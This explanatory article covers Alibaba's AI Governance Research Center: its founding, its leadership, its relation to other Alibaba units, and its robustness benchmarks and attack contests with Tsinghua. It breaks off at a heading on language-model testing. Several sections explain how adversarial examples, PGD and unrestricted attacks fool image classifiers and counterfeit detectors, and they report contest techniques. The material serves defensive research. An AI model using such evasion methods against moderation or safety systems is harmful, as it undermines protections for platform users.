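# Alibaba's AI Governance Research Center (AAIG): founding, leadership, structure and research

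## How Alibaba founded the center in 2021

Alibaba's AI Governance Research Center (AAIG) is a research group in the security organization of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba announced it on 13 July 2021 as a laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development. Its engineers develop software that recognizes harmful or prohibited content on online platforms and study how attackers get around such software. Since the arrival of chatbots, they have also worked on the safety of large language models, which write text on request. A different team develops Qwen, Alibaba's own family of these models.

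At its launch, the center dealt mainly with the use of AI to enforce rules on a marketplace. In English, "AI governance" usually refers instead to the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI. Most of what Alibaba announced in 2021 can be understood only in light of its security staff's earlier work.

### Security work before 2021

Jack Ma and 17 others founded Alibaba in Hangzhou in 1999. Ni (2014), then a senior director in the group's Security Department, told the World Intellectual Property Organization that sales on Alibaba's two large shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, passed one trillion yuan in 2012. *阿里巴巴在互联网平台模式下的知识产权保护实践*, Ni's paper, is about protecting intellectual property on a platform where other people do the selling. Merchants on Taobao write their own listings, so Alibaba, which never handles most of the goods, has to judge them from text, pictures and transaction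 records.

The department's most public work was fighting counterfeits. In 2016 police in Zhejiang province used information from Alibaba in an operation called Cloud Sword. They stopped 417 counterfeit production groups, involving 332 suspects and goods worth 1.43 billion yuan (about 205 million dollars), according to TechNode's *This is how Alibaba is using big data to fight fakes* (2016). On 25 July, officers raided 13 factories and shops, seized 15,000 memory modules and arrested 16 people on suspicion of selling fake Kingston and Samsung chips on Taobao, according to *Counterfeiters Can Run, But Can’t Hide from Alibaba’s Big Data* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site.

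Far more cases ended with the removal of a listing. Alibaba reported that in 2017 it took down 27 times as many listings on its own initiative as at the request of rights holders, and that takedown requests fell by 42%. These figures are Alibaba's own, and they count takedowns and requests rather than fakes. Requests may have fallen because there were fewer fakes, but they would also have fallen if the software had removed a large number of listings, including genuine ones.

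Alibaba also reported other forms of fraud. Its mobile security report for 2016, *阿里聚安全 2016 年报*, counted nearly 9,000 new samples of mobile malware a day and found imitations of 89% of popular apps. It named scalpers and people who collect promotional bonuses in bulk as the worst problem for online business that year. Both groups exploit the rules of sales campaigns without breaking into anything, so ordinary computer security does little against them. A separate unit, the Alibaba Security Response Center, handled break-ins. In 2019, the security conference HITB GSEC listed the unit's duties as network security, incident handling and rewards for people who report software flaws.

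The center descends most directly from the third branch of the work, content-risk detection, which is the automatic recognition of prohibited or harmful text, images and video. What counts as a risk in China is partly a political question. Zhu and Wang (2021), in *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, a study of AI-based content security, define the field to include whether content meets political, legal and moral requirements. Alibaba's own practice was similarly broad. During the live sales broadcasts of Double 11, the shopping festival of 11 November, its security team ran pornography detection and "sensitive-face recognition" on thousands of simultaneous streams. According to Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *AI-Powered Real-Time Content Risk Monitoring for Alibaba Live Streaming during Double 11*, the aim was to filter risky streams automatically and spare human reviewers most of the checking.

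### The teams that came before

By 2019 the security organization had its own AI group. Xue Hui, who later headed the center, led more than 50 engineers and scientists building "AI abilities" for the Security Department, according to the company's proposal for a contest at IJCAI, a large international AI conference (Alibaba, 2019). Xue was among the contest's organizers, as was Yuan He, who worked in the department on AI-based content moderation.

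Alibaba also had a laboratory for this work, the Turing Lab. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI* places it within Alibaba Security and describes one of its projects, a captcha (a puzzle that distinguishes people from programs) with slight distortions that people can tolerate but that defeat automatic solvers. The lab exhibited several products at the 2019 IJCAI conference, including Green Net (绿网), an AI service for detecting risky content, according to Youku Technology's *Alibaba Showcases AI Innovations in Entertainment and Security at IJCAI 2019*.

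Two years later Alibaba presented Green Net as a product of the new center. This and the overlap in subject matter make the Turing Lab the most likely predecessor, but that is an inference. Alibaba has not said publicly whether it renamed the Turing Lab, merged it with other teams or only moved Green Net to another group, and the evidence is consistent with all three. The accounts of the Turing Lab are condensed from company posts and describe what the lab worked on, but they lack the detail to establish what happened to it later.

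### The announcement of 13 July 2021

The fullest account of the launch is *阿里(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a short Chinese report from the financial news service AAStocks that the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART carried that day. The laboratory was to work on AI that is sustainable, reliable, trustworthy and usable. It would build trust mechanisms for the digital economy, punish conduct that harms merchants and users, protect and encourage innovation, and promote the healthy growth of the platform economy (business through large online intermediaries).

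"Punish" is an odd verb for a laboratory, since the platform penalizes merchants and the laboratory at most supplies the software that identifies them. The wording makes sense if Alibaba saw the new group as part of its enforcement system. The laboratory was also to build systems for identifying and assessing the risks of core technologies, an aim closer to what English speakers call AI governance.

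uSMART reported that the center had more than a hundred algorithm engineers. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*, published in English two days later, gives 120 researchers. The two numbers are compatible, and the difference between "engineers" and "researchers" may only reflect translation, although "engineers" better fits a team with a commercial product.

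Synced reported that the laboratory was "tackling over 200 AI applications" inside and outside Alibaba, which suggests about 200 projects. In the Chinese report, the number refers only to Green Net, a service used in more than 200 scenarios inside and outside the group that had served more than 10,000 business customers in total. The Chinese version is more plausible, because a staff of 120 could hardly run 200 separate applications, while a single detection service can easily serve 200 settings, such as product photographs, user comments or live video. Both reports evidently draw on the same company statement, so their agreement on a figure is not independent confirmation.

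The July 2021 announcement gave a public name to an existing operation. Synced credits the group with releasing a benchmark for attacks on AI and defenses against them, jointly with Tsinghua University, in June 2021. Either the group was already using its new name or Synced applied it retroactively, but in both cases its people were at work before July. The group also could not have gathered a hundred engineers and 10,000 customers in a month. If its core was the team of more than 50 that Xue led around 2019, it roughly doubled in two years, by hiring or by absorbing colleagues.

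Alibaba launched the center while under regulatory pressure. Chinese authorities issued antitrust guidelines for the platform economy in February 2021, and in April the market regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell exclusively on its sites. The promise to protect merchants and promote a healthy platform economy may look like a response to the regulator, although neither uSMART nor Synced makes that connection. The group's earlier history suggests that regulation was not the reason Alibaba created it. State pressure could still have influenced the choice of the word "governance" or the decision to announce the group, but this is conjecture.

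It is unknown when the laboratory became a "research center". Alibaba AAIG's GitHub page still had the name "Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory" in May 2024. This is weak evidence for a later change, since research groups often leave such pages untouched for years.

### From a listing to a decision

Alibaba's model for spotting counterfeits is an example of this sort of governance in practice. Suppose a new merchant on Taobao lists a brand-name memory module at a third of the usual price. According to China Internet Watch, the model computes a score between 0 and 100 from just over 100 features of the goods and the merchant, including the price, the online shop's decoration, past transactions, the merchant's pattern of product releases and consumer complaints. A score above 80 is usually a red flag.

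A low price alone may not be enough for the module to flag a listing, because honest merchants also hold clearance sales. But if the shop opened last week, posted 300 listings in one night and has already drawn complaints about faulty goods, each of these facts raises the score, perhaps to 91 (an invented number), and the listing needs a decision. The platform can remove it immediately, send it to a human reviewer or keep it as a lead for investigators. Alibaba has done all three. Green Net does a similar job for prohibited content. It assesses the risk of a picture or text, and the platform using the service acts on that assessment.

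The threshold is hard to set. In another hypothetical example, 1% of a million listings are fake, and a model catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine goods. It flags 9,000 fake listings and 9,900 genuine ones, so more than half of the flagged listings are genuine. A higher threshold spares honest merchants but lets more counterfeits through, so a platform that says it protects both merchants and users has to trade one group's losses against the other's.

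Alibaba still does this work, with newer tools. In March 2025, Taobao used real-time detection models to intercept nearly 100,000 manipulated product images, according to the OECD's *Taobao Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Fake Product Images* (2025). World IP Review's *Alibaba adapts to the age of AI fakes* (2025) reports that by October the company was using its Qwen 2.5 language model alongside human staff to combat counterfeits. It is not clear how much of this technology the center built.

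### The research lines

Alibaba named the center's research topics in 2021 without explaining what each was for. Most correspond to a weakness in the kind of scoring system just described.

Multimodal analysis combines several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. A program that reads only titles will miss a seller who writes a harmless title but shows the forbidden brand name in the photograph or says it aloud in a broadcast. Alibaba was already combining such data on Taobao's live sales shows. Zhou (2019), in *Big data tech combats counterfeits*, reports that the company used speech recognition, trademark detection and text recognition in several languages. Alibaba said it removed 96% of knockoffs before any sale, though this figure can only cover the knockoffs it eventually found.

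Adversarial learning deals with deliberate attempts to deceive a model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. Given a classifier f, an image x with the correct label y, and a loss L that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a bound ε. The bound is meant to keep the change too small for a human viewer to notice. This attack is non-targeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and makes L(f(x + δ), t) as small as possible. The usual defense is to generate such images and train the model on them with their correct labels.

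The 2019 contest had three tasks, covering both kinds of attack and the defense. Earlier competitions had not used images from online shops, but Alibaba supplied 110,000 product pictures in 110 categories. This made the contest similar to a problem Alibaba itself faced, because sellers of counterfeits have a strong incentive to alter flagged photographs so that they are accepted.

A causal network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects, with probabilities for each link. Complaints from buyers often accompany counterfeit goods, but a courier strike causes complaints too. A model that has learned only the correlation will penalize an honest shop during the strike. If the network has a separate arrow from late delivery to complaints, the model can give less weight to complaints caused by the strike.

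In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial, error and reward. In the multi-agent form, several programs learn at once in a shared environment, so each must adapt to others that are also changing. One obvious use is to simulate bonus collectors and the platform as agents, so that engineers can see which rules still work once the collectors have adapted. There is no record of whether the center used the method this way in 2021.

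Fairness and interpretability concern the people whom the software judges. Fairness researchers check, among other things, whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than about others, such as wrongly flagging small or new shops more often than large ones. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons behind a result. A merchant can contest a reason such as "300 listings in one night" but not a bare score of 91. The center's interest in these topics was consistent with its field. Writing in the same year, Zhu and Wang call for breakthroughs in adversarial machine learning and explainable AI as part of a national strategy for content security.

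This program did not include language models that answer users. Content-risk detection judges material that somebody else has made so that it can be blocked or removed. Safety alignment trains the model that produces the material so that its answers avoid harm and respect set rules. Alibaba now uses the term "safety alignment" in this sense for Qwen. Li reported in 2026 for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the company builds training material from some ten million real software vulnerabilities, uses it throughout the stages of Qwen's training and adds several rounds of safety alignment. The finished system also has layers of guardrails around it. Such layers can include a guardrail model, which is a separate model that checks another model's prompts or answers for risk. This applies content-risk detection to a chatbot, and the builders of Green Net already had much of the experience needed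 to do it.

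## Who leads the center and how it fits into Alibaba

Xue Hui (薛晖), who publishes in English as Hui Xue, reportedly heads the center. Alibaba has said little about its internal organization, so most of the evidence comes from job titles, author lists and the people it sends to speak at events. At least four other groups in the company work on AI governance or safety: an ethics committee, a policy institute, the cloud division and the team that builds Qwen.

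### Xue Hui's career

Synced named no head when it reported the launch in 2021. Xue was the obvious candidate, having already led the Security Department's AI group. By December 2023 Xue was a "researcher" in the Security Department and a member of Alibaba Group's ethics committee, according to *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023), a Huanqiu (环球网) report on a seminar in Beijing.

Alibaba gives the title "researcher" to senior staff, though it can sound junior in English. Wei Lin, for example, is a "researcher" at Alibaba Cloud and also senior director of its platform for building AI models, according to the speaker's note for Lin and Zhang's talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI*. Xue's title therefore fits the head of a research group, but other senior engineers would have it too.

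The center's own publications do not make Xue's role clear. *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the center's report on a language model trained to give safer answers, lists Xue last of five people under "Evaluation & Project Management & Coordination". That heading covers people who ran experiments and analyzed data as well as those who handled scheduling and coordinated teams, so either a director or a project manager could appear there. The list does show that Xue was still working with the center's staff in 2025.

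At the 2023 seminar, Xue said that more about AI is unknown than known, and that no company, university or institution could manage its development and governance alone. Xue added that Alibaba was building a "firewall" while breaking through the "ceiling" on what AI can do. Xue also described a tool from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, that looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans taken without contrast dye. Among more than 20,000 people, it had found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, and two patients with early-stage disease had since had successful surgery.

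Cancer screening has little to do with platform security, so the example suggests that Xue was speaking for the whole group. The remarks are compatible with almost any policy, because a firewall and a higher ceiling conflict only when a promising use is also risky, and Xue gave no rule for such cases.

Huanqiu attributes the line about the firewall and the ceiling first to the unnamed person in charge of the ethics committee and then to Xue, "a member" of it. The more likely explanation is that the reporter used *fuzeren* (负责人, "person in charge") loosely, as Chinese news reports often do for any official who speaks for a body, but Xue may have been running the committee by then.

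### The ethics committee

Alibaba set up this committee in 2022, a year after the center. Alizila's *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics* is an interview with its first head, Cheng Li, then the group's chief technology officer. Seven independent experts from technology, law and philosophy were to serve alongside people from DAMO Academy and Alibaba's legal and compliance teams. The committee would design an ethical framework for AI, including rules and ways of holding people accountable.

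It proposed six principles: AI should be human-centric, inclusive and honest, safe and reliable, protective of privacy, trustworthy and accountable, and open to collaboration. Xue's 2023 remark that no institution can govern AI alone closely matches the principle of collaboration.

Cheng wanted the committee to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation", but the practical examples in the interview were of business units improving their own products. Ranking goods by clicks brings still more buyers to shops that already sell a lot, so Alibaba had created a special section where small merchants' new products could get noticed. Taobao had also begun hiding buyers' phone numbers from merchants and couriers. Cheng gave no example of a project that the committee had stopped, which is unsurprising because it was about to launch, but Alibaba has not publicly described one since.

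The committee covers a wider and less technical range of issues than the center. Xue's membership gives the security engineers a voice on it, but does not necessarily mean that the center reports to the committee or carries out its decisions.

### AliResearch's AI Governance Center

AAIG is most easily mistaken for the AI Governance Center of AliResearch, Alibaba's policy institute. Fu Hongyu, who directs the AliResearch center, is also head researcher of the ethics committee. According to the University of Hong Kong's biography *Fu Hongyu*, Fu is responsible for research on AI governance and data regulation, has written on transparency and the assessment of AI's impact, and co-wrote an expert draft of an AI law for China. Fu's group therefore works on AI governance in the usual English sense.

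Fu's public statements concern the same subjects. Cai (2026), in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, reported for National Business Daily on an interview Fu gave in Chengdu that July during a series of events for the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. Fu compared governance to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car. Fu argued that the region's economies should first build basic capacity and then align their safety standards, and that they did not need a single regulator above them. Asked about an OpenAI model that had looked for security flaws on its own during a test, Fu said that attackers had an advantage over defenders and that governments and companies should use AI to protect infrastructure.

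Xue's colleagues at AAIG and Fu's group work on similar risks. Xue's colleagues are engineers who build attacks, tests and models, while Fu's group writes for legislators, regulators and other policy researchers. Both groups are part of Alibaba, and each has a member connected with the ethics committee, but there is no public evidence that either directs the other.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen team

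Alibaba Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and AI services, has its own staff for what it calls responsible AI. Lin and Zhang described protections at each stage of a customer's work, from preparing data to running the finished model. These protections include keeping data confidential during processing, controlling where a model may run so that nobody can copy it, and checking the content of its answers. Much of this protects the customer's property, and the content checks are closest to the center's work. Ouyang Xin, general manager of the division's security products, discussed the safety of language models in an interview with Alibaba Cloud.

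The Qwen team is another separate unit. It has worked within Tongyi Laboratory, Alibaba's main unit for developing AI models. Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, headed the laboratory around the end of 2025, according to Little Cat in *Alibaba's AI battlefield sees another move*. In September 2025 the Qwen team released a guardrail model, Qwen3Guard, under its own name, so it had the skills to build safety tools itself. How far the team shared data or staff with the center is unknown.

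### The annual governance reports

Alibaba has presented this divided work to the public in reports on AI governance, published every year or so since 2022. It published the December 2024 report, on the development and governance of large models, jointly with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that helps write technical standards. *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reports that Qian Lei, a vice president of Alibaba Group, spoke for the company at the accompanying seminar.

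Qian divided the controls into two kinds. The first makes the model itself safer, for instance by training it to refuse requests for stolen card numbers. Staff screen the data and label it for safety, add safety material during training, and test the model before launch to check that enough of its output passes in each category of risk. The second kind surrounds the finished model with external "fences", such as a filter that blocks stolen card numbers if the model supplies them anyway. Staff inspect these fences daily once people are using the model.

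The design is sensible, because a filter can catch some of what training misses. But its strength depends on details Qian did not give, such as the pass rate a model needs, who writes the test questions and how often a model fails. Liu reports several commercial figures from the same period, including a 97% cut within a year in the price of using Qwen through Alibaba's API.

The other Alibaba speaker was Yuan Yuan, the director of AliResearch, who described computing power, algorithms and data as the three drivers of AI. Liu's account doesn't mention Xue or the center. The center's engineers may have contributed to the report, since two of the controls, content labeling and filtering, are close to their specialty, but this is a guess.

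The evidence that the center was involved is somewhat stronger for the two earlier reports. In 2022 Alibaba published a white paper on the practice of "AI governance and sustainable development", almost word for word the name it had given the new laboratory a year before. The 2023 report, again with the standards institute, covered generative AI, and Xue spoke at its launch. However, Fu's biography lists *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *Generative AI Development and Governance* among Fu's works. If these are the same two reports under looser English titles, AliResearch wrote at least part of them. Xue appeared in 2023 as a committee member from the Security Department, and Huanqiu does not mention the center. Most plausibly, several groups contributed and Alibaba published the reports under the company's name.

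### Whether the center can delay a Qwen release

Qian's account implies that a Qwen model must pass a test before launch. Suppose the limit for harmful answers in some category is 1% and a new model gives them 3% of the time (both numbers are invented). The Qwen team could retrain the model, which takes time. Alibaba Cloud could put a stricter filter around it, which would help customers who use the model through its service but not people who download it and run it on their own machines. An executive could also accept the 3% rate and release the model on schedule. A safety group has real authority over releases only if it can block that last choice, or at least force someone more senior to make it openly.

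Alibaba has never said publicly that the center has this power, or named anyone who does. Its current *Model Governance* page repeats the six principles and lists four phases of safety work: algorithm design, model training, safety evaluation and content generation. The page does not describe what happens in each phase or who is responsible.

The page has far more detail on what users may not do. For example, they may not use Qwen for fraud, disinformation or child exploitation, or to infer employees' emotions at work unless the law allows it. A qualified professional must review the model's output before anyone acts on it in a high-risk medical, legal or financial decision. Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, and penalties range from warnings to legal action. The page mistakenly names "the Qwen model" as the party that may investigate violations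 and impose penalties. These measures apply to customers after release, so they don't limit Alibaba's decision to launch a model.

The center's publications give a little indirect evidence. Duan and colleagues built one version of Oyster-I on Qwen3-14B and reported that Qwen3-14B itself resisted complex attacks poorly. In this case at least, the center's staff were improving a Qwen model after its release. They may also advise the Qwen team before releases, in work that would normally stay confidential. Everything Alibaba has disclosed is consistent with either an advisory role or a formal veto that it has never mentioned. The advisory role is more likely, because Alibaba describes its controls at public seminars and would have good reason to mention an independent check on its releases.

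Outside assessments grade Alibaba or its models rather than AAIG itself. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which covers areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The grade reflects poorly on Alibaba's disclosed practices as a developer, but a company with that grade could still have a capable research group, particularly if the group had little say over releases. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety in China, also compares developers and their models.

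### The 2026 reorganization

In 2026 Alibaba concentrated control of its AI work at the top. Chief executive Wu Yongming (吴泳铭) formed a new unit, Alibaba Token Hub, and 28 days later set up a technology committee for the whole group with himself as head, according to Sina (新浪网), in *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026). He set up the committee on his 950th day as chief executive, a post he took in September 2023, which puts the committee in mid-April 2026 and Token Hub in March. Zhou Jingren is among the committee's members.

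Alibaba has not announced that the center moved into Token Hub or that its leadership changed. Since the center belonged to the security organization and Token Hub is an AI business, the simplest assumption is that it stayed where it was. The reorganization may still have affected its influence. If Wu's committee now settles disputes about models, a security group that wants to delay a release has to persuade the chief executive, who is also responsible for the commercial success of Alibaba's AI.

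Alibaba's choice of representatives that summer is consistent with a small public role for the center. On 17 July 2026 Alibaba Cloud co-organized a forum in Shanghai on "Global AI Governance and Sustainable Development", again nearly the center's name. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), an account from the host institution at Fudan University, names two guests from Alibaba: Tao Xuefei, Alibaba Cloud's president of public affairs, and Ding Yu, a vice president of Token Hub in charge of its Qoder business. Ding, a product executive, gave the talk on security, arguing that developers must build it into the architecture of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The guest list is incomplete, so someone from the center may also have attended.

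## Work with universities, starting from the 2021 robustness benchmark

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the center's best-documented academic partner. In June 2021, a month before Alibaba announced the center, the two released a platform for testing how well AI models withstand deliberate attacks. Synced referred to the platform as the Adversarial Benchmark and called it the first of its kind. Four years later, some of the same Tsinghua researchers were advising the center on language model safety.

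### Measuring robustness

These attacks are adversarial examples. For images, the usual limit on the attacker's change δ is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image. With ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may alter every pixel at once. Even a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, and many small changes in the right directions can together cause the model to give a wrong answer.

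The standard way to find those directions is projected gradient descent (PGD). A program calculates how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats, often a hundred times. This is a "white-box" attack, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

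A classifier that labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly has a clean accuracy of 90%. If it labels only 500 correctly when every image is under attack, its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, since a stronger one might make the classifier mislabel another 50 images and lower the figure to 45%. Many published defenses looked strong until researchers tested them with more thorough attacks.

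The second figure mattered to Alibaba in practice because a counterfeiter can retouch a rejected photograph and upload it again with almost no effort. If half of the retouched pictures get through, the counterfeiter needs two attempts on average. Green Net had the same problem with prohibited pictures.

### Who built the benchmark

Synced did not list the models, the attacks or the ranking. The platform was most likely ARES-Bench, a website at Tsinghua. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that Tsinghua's TSAIL group and Alibaba Security ran a contest that year and used the results to set up this benchmark. The identification is an inference from the matching partners, subject and timing.

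ARES-Bench tested image classifiers against PGD and two related attack methods, each run for 100 steps, and against the five best attacks from the contest. Its leaderboards ranked the defended models, and users could upload their own attacks or defenses.

Tsinghua did much of the groundwork. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, presented an earlier benchmark in 2020 and had no co-authors from Alibaba. Their software, ARES, also ran the 2021 contest, which Alibaba hosted on Tianchi, its site for data-science competitions. The Tsinghua group still offers the software, and the current version, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, also covers models that locate objects in a picture.

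The claim to be "first" is doubtful because Croce and colleagues had already opened a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020). It has since grown to more than 120 models, which it tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The Tsinghua and Alibaba platform may have been the first to accept new attacks as well as new defenses, which would make the claim true in a narrow sense.

### The two competitions of 2021

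In 2021, Tsinghua and Alibaba ran two contests for the *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The workshop's organizers included Xue Hui and Yuan He of Alibaba, Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley.

In the first contest, entrants wrote white-box attacks on models trained on adversarial examples. They started with 15 known models: 13 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, and two for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The top 100 teams then attacked 15 secret models, so attacks tailored to the first set lost their advantage. Twenty teams reached the final, where the organizers used 10,000 images from each dataset. Attacks could change an image by at most ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 for ImageNet. The organizers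 also limited attacks to an average of 100 gradient calculations per image to prevent teams from winning by brute force.

More than 1,600 teams took part but made only about 2,500 submissions, and Dong and colleagues counted roughly 100 high-quality attacks among them. The score was the average percentage of images that the models got wrong. A team from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China won with 51.104, and the sixth-placed team scored 50.887, a gap of about 22 images in 10,000.

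According to the third-placed team, the scores were so close because about half of the images were easy to break and about 40% were almost impossible, which left the teams competing over the remaining tenth. The winners' program gave up early on images it was unlikely to break and spent the saved steps on the others. They later tested the method on nearly 50 models and reported in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that it needed on average a tenth of the usual iterations and still found lower robust accuracy in every case. The close finish suggests that the attacks were near the limit of what the rules allowed. It is weaker evidence about the models' true robustness, because every entrant had to use the same kind of gradient information and could have missed the same weaknesses.

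The second contest was closer to Alibaba's own problem, because a dishonest seller cannot inspect the platform's model and has no reason to hide a change as long as buyers still recognize the product. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) therefore dropped the bound ε in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* and let entrants make large, visible changes to 15,000 photographs. The photographs came in three batches of 5,000, and the organizers replaced the target models after the first batch. For the final, five people compared each altered picture with the original, voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its quality. Each picture that fooled the model could earn up to one point, for a maximum of 5,000.

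Around 100 teams made 3,007 submissions. AdvRandom, a team from Peking University and the University of Waterloo, won with 2,210 points, ahead of GoodAdv with 2,114. The winners reported an average visual quality of 2.85 out of 5 for their own pictures and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. Combined with the final scores, these figures imply that GoodAdv fooled the model on about 92% of the final pictures and AdvRandom on about 78%. They cast doubt on the explanation by Chen and colleagues, who credited GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of its pictures because it had fooled the models only 46% of the time in the first round. GoodAdv's result is also less independent than the winner's, since two of its members appear among the organizers in the list of authors.

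### Building a sturdier classifier

Xue also co-wrote a paper on defense, *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, in which Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) looked for the parts of an image model that make it fragile. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and compares every patch with every other. The researchers changed one component of a small vision transformer at a time and measured its accuracy under a quick, single-step attack.

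The original model got 22.3% of the attacked images right. Accuracy rose to 31.9% when neighboring patches could exchange information in the layers between the comparisons. Limiting the comparisons to small windows of the picture, a design meant to save computation, reduced accuracy to 21.0%. The final model combined the helpful changes with two new techniques. One gives the model a learned weight for each pair of positions, so it can ignore irrelevant patches. The other crops, flips or adds noise to individual patches during training.

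A mid-sized version of the resulting model classified 81.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, against 79.9% for DeiT-S, a standard transformer of similar size. Under a five-step PGD attack, its accuracy was clearly higher than DeiT-S's, at 28.2% against 16.7%. But the attack was very mild. It could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 (ε = 1), and the model still misclassified more than 70% of the images.

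Training on adversarial examples improves robustness far more than a better design alone. In a later study, also co-authored by Xue, the best model trained this way kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4. That model was a Swin Transformer, which uses the local windows that Mao and colleagues had found harmful. A design that is weak after ordinary training can evidently do well after adversarial training.

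*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) enlarged ARES-Bench to 55 ImageNet models and replaced single scores with curves that plot accuracy against attack strength. The curves are useful because the ranking of two models can depend on the strength tested. In a hypothetical case, if one model scores 70% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 8, while another scores 60% and 40%, the first ranks higher at ε = 1 and the second at ε = 8. Liu and colleagues trace a disagreement in the literature over whether transformers are more robust than older networks to this kind of difference in measurement.

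They also found that, for a given design, adversarial training made models more resistant to attack but less accurate on most sets of pictures that differ naturally from the training data, for example in viewpoint or style. A marketplace using such a model could catch more doctored photographs but make more mistakes about genuine photographs that are unusual.

### Robustness research today

These results are now old, but the problem remains unsolved. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the best model in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* table has a robust accuracy of 71.1%. The table has only three entries, so better models may exist. Still, this model fails on nearly three in ten tiny pictures under attack, with only ten categories to choose from, which makes it far less reliable than a person.

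Testing is also still inconsistent. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which introduces a benchmark for attacks, finds that many assessments use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. The 2021 contest avoided unequal computation by giving every entrant the same computing budget.

Alibaba's engineers continued this work after chatbots arrived. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for training and evaluating image models that must handle attacks and unfamiliar data. Four of the six authors, including Xue, were at Alibaba. The others were Hang Su of Tsinghua and Zhao Li of Zhejiang University. A Zhao Li from Alibaba served on the 2021 workshop's program committee, so the link with Zhejiang may have come through a former colleague.

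### From contests to advice

By 2025 some of the same researchers were involved in the center's work on language models. *Oyster-I* lists 13 people under "Advisory Board and Domain Experts" without giving their affiliations. At least seven of these names also appear in the records of the 2021 workshop and contests. Other papers and the workshop's lists give their affiliations, assuming that identical names belong to the same people.

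| Adviser | Documented affiliation | Part in the 2021 events |
|---|---|---|
| Yinpeng Dong | Tsinghua and the company RealAI (2023) | Workshop organizer |
| Jun Zhu | Tsinghua and RealAI (2023) | Workshop organizer |
| Hang Su | Tsinghua (2025) | Workshop organizer |
| Yichi Zhang | Tsinghua (2021) | Member of GoodAdv |
| Xingxing Wei | Beihang University (2021) | Co-author of a workshop paper |
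| Xingjun Ma | Deakin University (2021), later Fudan University | Program committee |
| Yuefeng Chen | Alibaba (2025) | Co-author of both contest reports |

The list includes Chen, so not everyone on it is an outsider. According to *Oyster-I*, the advisers gave guidance and feedback during the project and shaped its direction. This role tied them less closely to the project than joint authorship would have, but it does not make them independent reviewers of the finished model.

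Some academic collaborators apparently joined the center. Ranjie Duan was at Swinburne University in Australia when the vision transformer paper appeared, and in 2025 was listed first among the core contributors to Oyster-I. Contests and joint papers are also a good way for a company to find people to hire, although Alibaba has not described them that way.

The center's recorded work with universities includes joint papers, competitions and advice, with Tsinghua involved in each, but no formal joint laboratory. The benchmark, contest and toolkit papers list no such laboratory among their affiliations. The 2023 study lists a joint machine-learning center as an affiliation for its Tsinghua authors, but Tsinghua's partner in that center is the German engineering company Bosch.

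Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group also jointly drafted *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a policy paper on global AI governance and China's approach to it. The paper is poor evidence that the center has another partnership, because its subject is much closer to AliResearch's work than to that of Xue's engineers.

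## How the center's work changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two years several of the Alibaba engineers behind the image contests were publishing on language models. A tester can evaluate an image classifier by counting its mistakes because it picks labels from a fixed list, but a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, so the tester must first decide which answers are harmful. Alibaba's engineers started with that problem, later trained a model to give safer answers, and in 2026 released a filter that checks other models' answers.

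### Writing and judging test questions

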